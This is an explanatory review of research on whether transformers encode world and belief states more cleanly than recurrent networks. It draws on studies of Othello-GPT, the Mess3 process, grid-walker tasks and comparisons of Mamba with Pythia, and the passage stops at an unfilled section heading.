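# Do transformers learn more structured world representations than recurrent networks?

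## Sequence models and world representations

A sequence model is a program that reads a series of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. The symbols may be letters, moves in a board game or the readings of a noisy instrument. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives more probability to the symbols that actually came next in many example sequences. The model is trained only on the symbols, but they usually come from some underlying process, such as a game on a board or a walk through a grid of streets. Tracking this process can often help the model predict the next symbol. Researchers say a network has a world representation when its internal activity carries information about the situation behind the symbols.

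Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, such as GPT-2 and its successors, can use all earlier symbols directly at each position. Researchers disagree about whether transformers learn more structured world representations than recurrent networks trained on the same sequences. The question grew out of work on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) showed that the board state could be recovered from the model's activations. That result made learned world states a popular subject, but most of the studies that followed looked at transformers.

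Most of the evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, where researchers can calculate exactly both the best possible prediction and the situation that produced the symbols. Nobody can do this for English text, but a result about random walks on a grid may not hold for a large language model.

### Two ways of reading a sequence

A recurrent network carries a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length, from each step to the next. If hₜ is this vector (the hidden state) after step t, and xₜ is the symbol at that step, then

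hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

with the same function f at every step. In the plainest version, which *Depth-Gated LSTM* (2015) gives as its starting point, f multiplies the old state and the new symbol by two weight matrices, adds the results, and squashes each number with a function such as tanh. A last layer turns hₜ into probabilities for the next symbol. Everything the network can use about the past has to pass through hₜ. If the update overwrites some detail at step 10, no later step can get it back.

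The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gives the recurrent network better control over what it overwrites. It adds a memory cell and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. Multiplying entry by entry, the update is

new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate
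new hidden state = output gate × squashed new cell

The candidate is new content computed from the same two inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate sets whether the old content stays, and the output gate sets whether the cell affects the output at this step. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the cell can hold a number almost unchanged for a long time.

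*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each changing one component, over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the variants clearly beat the standard design, and performance suffered most without the forget gate, which was a later addition to the LSTM, or without the squashing of the output. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a similar but simpler design that merges the input and forget gates into one. Newer recurrent models such as Mamba, a state-space model, make the update linear in the state so that training can run in parallel.

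A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position in the sequence, rather than a single state that passes from step to step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the symbol at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

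Two kinds of block write to the stream. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. An attention block moves information between positions, and Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues gave the standard formula for it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The block computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It takes the dot product of one position's query with each key, divides by the square root of the key dimension dₖ, and applies softmax to get positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values. In a GPT-2-style transformer, a mask limits each position to itself and the positions before it.

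Suppose each symbol is a step along a line, and the sequence so far is right, right, left. A recurrent network can keep a running total and update it with each symbol, holding 1, then 2, then 1. An attention block can instead weigh the three steps equally and average +1, +1 and −1 to get 1/3, which gives the same location when multiplied by the number of steps. The recurrent network makes three updates in a row, while the attention block combines all the steps in one operation, and they end up holding different quantities. Much of the disagreement about structure is about whether differences of this kind are deep or superficial.

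### World states, belief states and sufficient statistics

The world state is the true situation behind the sequence at a given moment, such as the position of the pieces or the walker's location. Sometimes the symbols determine it completely, as when a walker's starting point and moves are all known. Often they give only partial information, and then an ideal observer can have at most a belief state, which is the probability it would assign to each possible world state after seeing the sequence so far.

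Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study such beliefs for hidden Markov models, which are random processes that hop between unseen states and emit a symbol at each hop. Write the current belief as a row of probabilities η. For each symbol x there is a matrix Tₓ, whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. On seeing x, the observer replaces η with

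η′ = ηTₓ / (sum of the entries of ηTₓ)

The multiplication accounts for the hop and for the evidence in the symbol, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

A small case shows the arithmetic. A machine has two hidden states. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, and then it prints a letter. The right letter is A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the machine prints the right letter 80% of the time. The observer starts from even odds, and the possible first switch leaves them even because it is equally likely in both directions. Then an A appears. The belief in state 1 becomes

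(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Before the second letter the machine may have switched, which pulls the belief back to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second A then raises it to

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.592 / 0.644 ≈ 0.92

The table carries the example one letter further, with a B.

| Letter seen | Belief in state 1 just before it | Belief just after it | Chance that the next letter is A |
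|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The belief in state 1 is a single number. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same future probabilities, so the observer can keep the belief and discard the letters. This makes the belief a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything needed to predict the future. A cruder summary, such as a count of As and Bs, is not sufficient here, because A, A, B leaves the belief at 0.56 while B, A, A leaves it at 0.84. For other processes a count is nearly enough. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies random walkers on a grid that have to reach a fixed endpoint, or one of two, after a set number of steps. It shows that the walker's position and the time are together sufficient, so the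 path taken is irrelevant.

A statistic that is sufficient for predicting the next symbol may not be sufficient for predicting all later symbols. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the next digit is the random one. An observer who sees 1 followed by 0 cannot tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give even odds for the next digit, but they have different beliefs about where they are in the cycle and make different forecasts for the digit after that. A network trained only to predict the next symbol might therefore seem free to merge the two cases.

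To predict as well as possible at every later step, a recurrent network needs its hidden state hₜ to be a sufficient statistic for those steps, because hₜ is all it keeps of the past. A transformer's stored vectors need only be sufficient together, because later positions can use the vectors at earlier positions as well as the latest one. Storing the entire sequence is a trivial way to be sufficient, so a representation is interesting when it is compact, or at least makes the relevant quantity easy to find.

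### Measuring what the activations contain

Researchers usually look for such a quantity with a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Researchers were already probing recurrent networks before transformers existed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this early work, which included predicting grammatical properties from the hidden states of recurrent translation systems.

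A linear probe predicts the quantity y from the activation vector a as Wa + b, where the matrix W and the offset b are fitted by least squares. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the world state itself from information about the input that remains in the activations, and its success would show little about the network.

The score is normally R², the share of variance that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. One can run the regression in either direction. The decoding fit measures how well the activations predict the world state, while the encoding fit measures how much of the variation in the activations the world state accounts for.

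A network's activation vector might have just two entries, one equal to the world state with variance 1 and the other an unrelated quantity with variance 3. The decoding fit is then 1, because the probe can ignore the second entry, but the encoding fit is only 0.25, because the world state explains one of the four units of variance. The encoding fit can also be the higher of the two. If the world state is a location on a map that varies equally east-west and north-south, and the network holds only the east-west coordinate, the encoding fit is 1 and the decoding fit is 0.5.

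Researchers also compare two networks directly, without naming any particular quantity. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, for this. Feed the same n inputs to both networks and put the activations into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting the average from each column, linear CKA is

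CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. In effect the score asks whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one rotates either set of activations or scales it up uniformly. Stretching a single direction does change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way: they proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart once each has as many independent directions as there are inputs.

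Because CKA is sensitive to variance, it can be low even when two networks hold the same world state. For example, a linear probe reads the state perfectly from both the two-entry network above and a second network that holds only the world state. Yet the CKA between them is 1/√10, or about 0.32, because the unrelated quantity accounts for most of the first network's variance.

### Four meanings of "more structured"

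With these tools one can give the word "structured" at least four meanings. The studies do not all use the same one.

The weakest criterion for a world representation is that a simple probe can decode the world state, or the belief state, from the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use this idea to define a world model: a network contains one if a simple function of its activations gives the same result as a simple description of the world. They look at activations because good predictions alone are not enough, since a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly without modelling the game. They add that the state should be harder to decode from the raw input than from the activations. Simple tasks may not meet this condition. For example, a walker's position is the sum of its moves, so for sequences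 of a known length a linear function of the raw moves recovers it.

Transformers and recurrent networks look similar in how well their representations can be decoded. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) found that linear maps recover the predicted arrangement of belief states from plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, and that the fit is much worse for networks with random weights.

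In a stronger sense, a network represents the world if the world state accounts for most of the variance in its activations, which the encoding fit measures. On the grid walkers, both families reach or come close to the Bayes-optimal loss, the lowest prediction loss possible on that process, and probes recover position and time from both. But position and time account for 0.86 to 0.99 of the variance in the transformers' activations and only 0.48 to 0.79 in the recurrent networks' hidden states. Two details limit the comparison. The transformer figures come from just after the attention block, where the state shows most clearly, and recurrent networks have no exact counterpart to that point. The fits also use activations averaged over all paths that lead to the same position and time, so traces of the particular path do not lower either family's score.

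Neither fit shows that the network uses the state in computing its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that the activations may split into two parts, with the world state in one part and the later layers reading only the other. An intervention tests for this by changing the state inside the network and checking whether the predictions change to match. Their example is an LSTM that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they held the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. Donnelly and Roegiest later questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, with results that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider unclear. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also ran interventions on Othello-GPT, so there are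 positive results for both transformers and recurrent networks. Because these results come from different data and different kinds of state, they do not show which family uses its state more.

The fourth meaning is reuse. A network that has learned the world state should use it when learning a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive bias probe, which, unlike an ordinary probe, retrains the network itself. They create many small tasks, each of which gives every world state a random label of 0 or 1. For each task, they fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences and test its predictions on other sequences. If the network relies on the world state, its predictions should be the same for two sequences that end in the same state, and often different for sequences that end in different states.

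One of their worlds is a line with five positions. After ordinary next-symbol training, the top prediction of every network they tried was always a legal move, but the networks scored differently on the new tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the LSTM scored 0.78 for treating the same state alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. This reverses the ranking from the encoding fit on the grid walkers, although the task and the networks are different. On Othello, the LSTM loses its lead over the transformer on both scores, so the result does not show that recurrent networks do better in general.

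## The view that the data fix the representation

Some researchers expect transformers and recurrent networks to learn the same world representation, because any network must tell apart pasts that lead to different futures to predict well, and the data alone determine which pasts those are. In 2024, Shai and colleagues expected that other architectures, such as Mamba, would hold the same belief states as their transformers. Riechers and colleagues went further and called the arrangement of these states "universal". Part of the argument is a theorem, and the rest depends on experiments.

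### The argument from optimal prediction

The theorem comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) sort all possible pasts into classes called causal states, where two pasts share a state exactly when they give the same probabilities to every possible future. They prove that the causal state is as useful for prediction as the entire past. They also prove that any other summary that predicts equally well cannot combine pasts from different causal states, except for pasts that have probability zero.

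The reason is that merging costs accuracy. Take the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and suppose the observer knows the point in the cycle. The next digit is certain when a 0 is due, and it is certain when a 1 is due. A summary that merged these two situations would have to give even odds, which leaves one bit of uncertainty where there was none. In general, a merged state can only forecast the average of the separate forecasts p₁, p₂, …, weighted by how often each situation occurs (λ₁, λ₂, …), and the entropy H, which measures uncertainty, satisfies

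H(λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …) ≥ λ₁H(p₁) + λ₂H(p₂) + …

The two sides are equal only if the merged forecasts were the same to begin with.

A belief state determines the probability of every future, so it determines the causal state. If the hidden Markov model has no redundant states, the causal state also determines the belief state. Any optimal predictor, whether a transformer, an LSTM or something else, must then carry the belief state in some form.

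This is a strong result, but it only sets a minimum on what an optimal summary must keep. A summary can keep more distinctions than it needs, up to the entire past. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that the causal states are the simplest of the optimal summaries, but ordinary training does not penalise a network for remembering more. The theorem also assumes optimal prediction of futures of every length, whereas a network is trained to predict the next symbol and only gets close to the optimum.

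It is fairly safe to infer that a recurrent network trained to predict the next symbol also represents information about the whole future, because its hidden state is all it keeps of the past. Shai and colleagues accept that this reasoning is much less clear for transformers, which can go back to earlier positions. A single position in a transformer may need only the information required to predict the next symbol, so the reasoning only motivates a hypothesis there.

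The theorem also does not settle how a network should arrange the belief states. Any code would do, as long as each causal state has its own. The case for a particular geometry comes from linear algebra. In the notation of the previous section, the probability of a future string x₁x₂…x_L is the sum of the entries of

ηTₓ₁Tₓ₂…Tₓ_L

which is linear in the belief η. If one belief lies halfway between two others, all its forecasts lie halfway between theirs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a short version of this derivation and concludes that pasts with nearby belief vectors must make similar predictions.

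This makes one arrangement of the beliefs natural, but a network does not have to use it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves one of their tasks perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. The output layer does not require a linear encoding either. It applies softmax to a linear function of the activations, so the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities must be linear in the activations, but the probabilities themselves need not be. Whether trained networks encode the beliefs linearly is therefore an empirical question.

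### Mess3 and its fractal of beliefs

Much of the evidence comes from Mess3, a hidden Markov model that works like the two-state machine in the previous section but has three states and three letters. With the usual settings, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then prints a letter, which matches the new state 85% of the time.

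A belief now consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty in one of the three possibilities. The observer starts at the centre. Seeing an A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), near the first corner. A second A raises the first probability to 0.97, while a B after the first A would move the belief to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

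Each letter has its own update rule, which shrinks the whole triangle into a bent copy near that letter's corner. There are three possible beliefs after one letter, nine after two, and so on. The full set of beliefs is a fractal, with clusters inside clusters at every scale, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the beliefs. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, which became sharper during training. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the output collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

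Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents more than its forecast of the next letter, because the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief. Shai and colleagues also tried a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer therefore kept distinctions that were not needed to forecast the next bit. However, the probe worked only on the activations of all layers joined into one vector, not on those of any single layer.

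If the data fix the representation, the decoded beliefs should become more exact as training continues. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did (*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*). Prediction loss and probe error both fell smoothly. But in a single run ten times longer still, the probe error eventually rose again and began to level off.

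Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size, which cannot compute the exact beliefs, may settle on a nearby arrangement that it can express. If it passes close to the exact beliefs on the way, the error will fall and then rise to a constant. The evidence is a single run, and the illustrative model does not fit the curve in detail. But if the explanation is right, the data fix the representation only approximately, and the architecture affects how it differs from the exact beliefs.

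### Four architectures on the same processes

Riechers and colleagues made the comparison needed to test this view. They trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network on each of four processes, 16 networks in all. One process, Mess3, is ordinary in the sense that a hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it. They call a process "quantum" if no such model could generate it but a small quantum system could. They call it "post-quantum" if no finite quantum system could generate it either, but a more general linear model with a few dimensions could.

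The sequences are ordinary strings of symbols, and the networks run on ordinary computers. The labels describe only the most compact model of the data. In such a model, the belief is still a short vector, updated by the same kind of rule, but its entries need not be probabilities of hidden states.

| Process | Number of symbols | Compact model that generates it | Does the next-symbol forecast determine the belief? |
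|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | Hidden Markov model with three states | Yes |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | One quantum bit | Yes |
| FRDN | 2 | One three-level quantum system | No |
| Moon | 3 | Post-quantum model with three dimensions | Yes |

Every network had four layers of width 64 and read eight symbols at a time. Riechers and colleagues concatenated the activations of all four layers at the latest symbol into a vector of 256 numbers, then fitted a linear probe from this vector to the beliefs. They fitted the probe on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, giving more weight to more likely sequences.

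Two comparisons tested whether a good fit was meaningful. One used the same networks with random, untrained weights. The other kept the trained networks but replaced the true beliefs with those of a Markov-order-3 model, which uses only the last three symbols. On the Bloch Walk, that model has 64 states and each layer has 64 units, so a layer was large enough to represent it.

All four architectures fitted the true beliefs better than they did in either comparison. For the transformer and the LSTM, Riechers and colleagues also took pairs of sequences from Mess3, the Bloch Walk and Moon, and compared the cosine similarity between the two decoded beliefs with that between the two true beliefs. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for both networks on all three processes. When order-3 beliefs replaced the true beliefs, the R² was 0.50 to 0.88 on Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on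 Moon.

These numbers are impressive, but the similarities are computed from the probe's output rather than from the raw activations. A probe that predicts the beliefs accurately will also get the angles between them about right, so the R² is mostly evidence that the probe fits, and only weak evidence of how the network arranges its activations.

The three processes behind these numbers also share the weakness of Mess3. Their defining matrices make the belief a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a network that held only those probabilities in linear form would pass the test. FRDN is the exception, because its forecast is a single number but its belief takes more than one number to describe. All four architectures did well on FRDN too, but it is a small test. One of its two symbols resets the belief to a fixed value, so the belief depends only on how many steps have passed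 since the last reset, or since the start if there has been none. Sequences of up to eight symbols therefore produce at most 16 different beliefs, and a probe with 256 inputs has a lot of freedom to fit them. The probe fit the untrained networks less well, which suggests that this freedom does not fully explain the result.

The appendices also show that the comparison was less even than it looks. With the same depth and width, the transformer has about 200,000 parameters, the LSTM about 118,000 and the plain recurrent network about 30,000. Riechers and colleagues also used smaller and fewer batches for the transformers on FRDN and Moon, because those transformers trained better that way. Those two transformers trained on 320 sequences per epoch, compared with 25,600 for the recurrent networks. The study used a single random seed, so its results do not show how much two networks of the same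 kind would differ. It is good evidence that all four architectures can learn a linear encoding of the beliefs, but it could easily have missed a modest difference in how well they do so.

### How far "universal" goes

The probe measures only how well the belief can be decoded and ignores how much of the network's activity the belief takes up. On the grid walkers, transformers and recurrent networks differ in how much it takes up. Riechers and colleagues found that a linear probe can universally recover the belief, which is a weaker claim than that the representations are the same.

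Joining the layers also obscures a difference between recurrent networks and transformers. In a plain recurrent network or a GRU, the hidden vectors of all the layers together are everything the network carries to the next step. If the network predicts optimally, the theorem guarantees that these vectors contain the belief, leaving open only whether they encode it linearly. In a transformer, the joined vector covers only one position, so the theorem does not guarantee that it contains the belief. The same good score is therefore more surprising for the transformer. A good score for the joined vector also does not show which layer holds the belief, or whether any single layer holds all of it. Riechers and colleagues report the fit for each layer on the Bloch Walk. In both the transformer and the LSTM, later layers fit better than early ones, and the joined vector fits best.

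The architecture clearly affects the transformer's internal representations. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on variants of Mess3 and found a different fractal in the residual stream between the attention block and the MLP block.

The exact update takes the letters one at a time, and each letter's effect depends on the belief at that point. An attention block processes all the letters at once and adds up their separate contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues found that it approximates the sum of the belief before any letter and, for each letter, the correction that letter alone would justify. Older letters count for less, because each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step that has passed, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other states.

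The sum counts repeated evidence too heavily. If x is 0.15 and the letter matches the state 60% of the time, the exact belief in state 1 levels off at 0.82 after a long run of As, but the sum of separate corrections reaches 0.93. The MLP block then transforms this intermediate pattern into the true arrangement of beliefs. A recurrent network could in principle apply the exact update at each step and never form the intermediate pattern.

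The same analysis predicts a case in which a transformer fails. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with a single attention head predicted worse on such processes and represented the beliefs incompletely, and adding a second head solved the problem. Whether the network could represent what the data required therefore depended on its design.

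### Mamba and transformers on natural text

In all these experiments, a small random process generates the whole language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that transformers may track beliefs in such a setting without doing so in natural language. Nobody can write down the true belief state for real text, so studies of language models compare the networks with each other instead, mostly transformers with Mamba, which performs about as well as a transformer of the same size.

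In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a small Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

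The average best correlation was 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search between Pythia and a second Pythia with a different random seed, and got 0.76. Even two sets of features from the same Pythia model reached only 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Matching features also tended to sit at the same relative depth in the two models.

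However, the agreement is strongest for the simplest features. The pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single words, punctuation marks or digits, and detecting these is useful to any model that processes the same text. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two models could share most of the simple features and still differ in how they represent the situation the text describes.

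Wang and colleagues also found a difference in how the models move information. Both can continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence, using similar steps. But Mamba tends to write a token into its recurrent state one position late, after a short filter has mixed it with its neighbours. The transformer shows no such delay. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched the features of another Mamba and Pythia pair over ten million tokens and likewise found no systematic divergence, though he calls this support preliminary.

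The two families differ more in the overall shape of their activations. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied transformers and Mamba models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. In the transformers, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variance, whereas in the Mamba models the variance is spread much more evenly. Attention seems to cause this concentration. In Jamba2, which mixes both kinds of layer, each attention layer concentrated the variance further, and the Mamba layers after it spread it out again.

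The models' representations are similar at a finer scale. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens in Pythia and Mamba, and the neighbours overlapped heavily at matching depths. They also computed CKA after rescaling the activations so that no direction dominated. The similarity was high among sentences about one kind of fact, such as capitals or occupations, but much lower across general text. Pythia's neighbourhoods resembled Mamba's after about 4% of its training, while the overall shape of its representations took about 25% to settle.

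The dominant direction in the transformers does not seem to hold extra facts. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the directions with the most variance, probes for factual relations lost about as much accuracy in the transformers as in the Mamba models. The data may thus largely fix which inputs a model represents as similar, while the architecture influences how much of the activity lies along each direction.

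This supports a moderate version of the view but does not directly test the argument from optimal prediction. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream because transformers and Mamba both have one between their layers, which allows a like-for-like comparison. The argument is about what a network carries from one step to the next. In Mamba, that is a separate recurrent state, which they did not examine.

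## The view that transformers separate world state more cleanly

A linear probe can recover the same beliefs from transformers and LSTMs, and Riechers and colleagues call the two belief geometries "essentially identical". But the probe could succeed on both networks even if one represented the world state along a few straight directions and the other represented it along a curve or mixed it with information about earlier inputs. There is some evidence that transformers represent the state in a simpler form because of how attention combines earlier symbols.

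Most of this evidence comes from a study of grid walkers. In *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) trained six transformers on random walks that have to end at a given point. Their later, expanded version of the study, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, adds recurrent networks.

### Random walks with a fixed end

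A walker starts at the origin of a square grid and moves one unit left, right, down or up at each step. It must be at its endpoint p after T steps, and all paths that do so are equally likely. The comparison with recurrent networks uses T = 20. The networks receive only the first eight moves, as the symbols L, R, D and U, and must infer everything else from the statistics of many walks.

Each network trains on one of three variants. Walker L has to return to the origin, so its walks are loops. Walker D has to reach a point away from the origin. Walker O can end at either of two points.

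Position and time are enough to predict the whole future because they determine how many ways there are to finish the walk. Let N(x, n) be the number of paths of n steps from position x to the endpoint. With n = T − t steps left, the probability of a move Δ is

P(Δ) = N(x + Δ, n − 1) / N(x, n)

Applying the formula again gives the probability of the move after that, and so on to the end. The formula does not depend on the path the walker took to x. Walker O needs no further information, because the chance that it is heading for each endpoint also depends only on position and time.

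Predicting only the next move requires less information. With a single endpoint, the odds depend only on (p − x)/n, the average displacement per step that the walker still needs, which is two numbers rather than the three needed for position and time. For example, a loop walker back at the origin is equally likely to move in any direction whether it has taken two steps or six. If it then moves right, the chance of stepping straight back is 0.280 in the first case, with 17 steps left, and 0.290 in the second, with 13 left. A network that represented the two cases identically at the origin could still predict the next move perfectly, but would predict the one after slightly less well.

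### How attention finds the position

In the transformers, attention spreads its weight almost evenly over the moves so far. Left and right have opposite codes, as do up and down, so averaging the codes gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps t, or x_t/t and y_t/t. The network also adds a code for each place in the sequence to its input. The average of these codes depends only on t, so it encodes the number of steps taken. Brenner and colleagues therefore describe the state with three coordinates: x_t/t, y_t/t and log t.

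The clock is necessary because averaging loses the number of steps. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that attention without position codes or a causal mask preserves only the proportions of the symbols, so it cannot distinguish "10" from "1100". On the grid, the walks right-up and right-right-up-up both average to (0.5, 0.5), although they end at (1, 1) and (2, 2). If each walk is the start of a 20-step loop, the chance that the next move is left is 0.28 after the first walk and 0.31 after the second.

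Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal had already found this kind of averaging in a different task, in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). They trained small transformers on strings in which two kinds of bracket each had to balance separately. The natural way to follow such a string is to count the open brackets of each kind. In a trained one-layer model, attention was uniform and its output correlated at about 0.99 with the number of open brackets divided by the length of the string. Opening and closing brackets had codes of similar size and opposite sign. An LSTM can keep the count more directly, by adding to or subtracting from its cell as each bracket arrives.

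A short walk shows what remains to be done after attention. Suppose a loop walker moves right, up, right, right. It is now at (3, 1) with 16 steps left, and the average of its moves is (0.75, 0.25). When the walker is not too far from its endpoint for the time remaining, the probability of a move Δ is approximately proportional to

exp(−2 (x − p)·Δ / (T − t − 1))

Here x − p is (3, 1) and T − t − 1 is 15, so the exponent is −0.4 for a move right, 0.4 for left, −0.13 for up and 0.13 for down.

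| Next move | Weight from the formula | Approximate probability | Exact probability from counting paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.49 | 0.357 | 0.352 |
| Down | 1.14 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Up | 0.88 | 0.209 | 0.211 |
| Right | 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

To get from the average to these odds, the network has to multiply (0.75, 0.25) by t/(T − t − 1), which is 4/15 at this point. This factor rises from 1/18 after the first move to 7/12 after the seventh, so the effect of the same average grows about tenfold. The MLP block does the multiplication, and it can combine the average with the clock because both are in the residual stream at the same position.

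Three of the original six transformers were trained on loops of 20, 200 and 1,000 steps, and the other three on walks ending four units to the right. For the 20-step loop, 99% of the variance in the last normalisation layer was in two of its 128 dimensions, the number that the next-move odds require. Agreement with the ideal predictions was weaker for longer walks. That makes sense, because a walker three units from home with nearly 1,000 steps left has almost even odds in every direction, so tracking its position improves the network's predictions very little.

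### Thirty-six transformers and sixty recurrent networks

The expanded study trained 12 transformer designs and 20 recurrent designs on each variant. The transformers had one or two layers, one or two attention heads per layer, and heads of width 32, 64 or 128. The recurrent networks were LSTMs and GRUs with one or two layers and hidden states of 16 to 256 numbers.

| Variant | Endpoint | Transformers: loss above the optimum, in millionths | Recurrent networks: loss above the optimum, in millionths |
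|---|---|---|---|
| Walker L | The origin | 10 to 12 | 4 to 8 |
| Walker D | One other point | 4 to 6 | 3 to 21 |
| Walker O | Either of two points | 19 to 138 | 50 to 2,547 |

These margins are slightly less impressive than they look, because the moves are hard for any model to predict. On Walker L, a model that always gave each direction a probability of 1/4 would have a loss only about 1%, or 10,000 millionths, above the optimum. Every network still closed about 99.9% of that gap, and the recurrent networks did slightly better than the transformers. The two families differ more on Walker O, where 12 of the 20 recurrent networks have a higher loss than the worst transformer, mostly because the narrow ones perform poorly.

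Linear probes recover the position and time coordinates from both transformers and recurrent networks. The encoding fit is higher in the transformers just after attention (0.86 to 0.99) than in the recurrent hidden states (0.48 to 0.79).

Transformers and recurrent networks also differ when compared by CKA. Brenner and colleagues compared the residual stream of one transformer per variant with the hidden states of all the recurrent networks. The scores were about 0.5 to 0.7 on Walkers L and D, and lower on Walker O. The recurrent networks were very similar to one another, whatever their width, depth or type of cell. But the transformer's residual stream also changed a lot from one stage to the next, so its score against a recurrent network depends on which stage is used.

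Among recurrent networks, the task affects the geometry more than the design does. When Brenner and colleagues plotted the main directions of variance at width 128, both LSTMs and GRUs showed a nearly two-dimensional dome on Walker L and a three-dimensional bowl on Walker D. On Walker O, the shape depended more on the network's capacity.

On Walkers L and D, transformers and recurrent networks predict almost equally well, but their activations have different geometries. This is good evidence that the data and the loss alone do not determine the geometry, but weaker evidence that transformers separate world state more cleanly.

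### Whether the coordinates favour transformers

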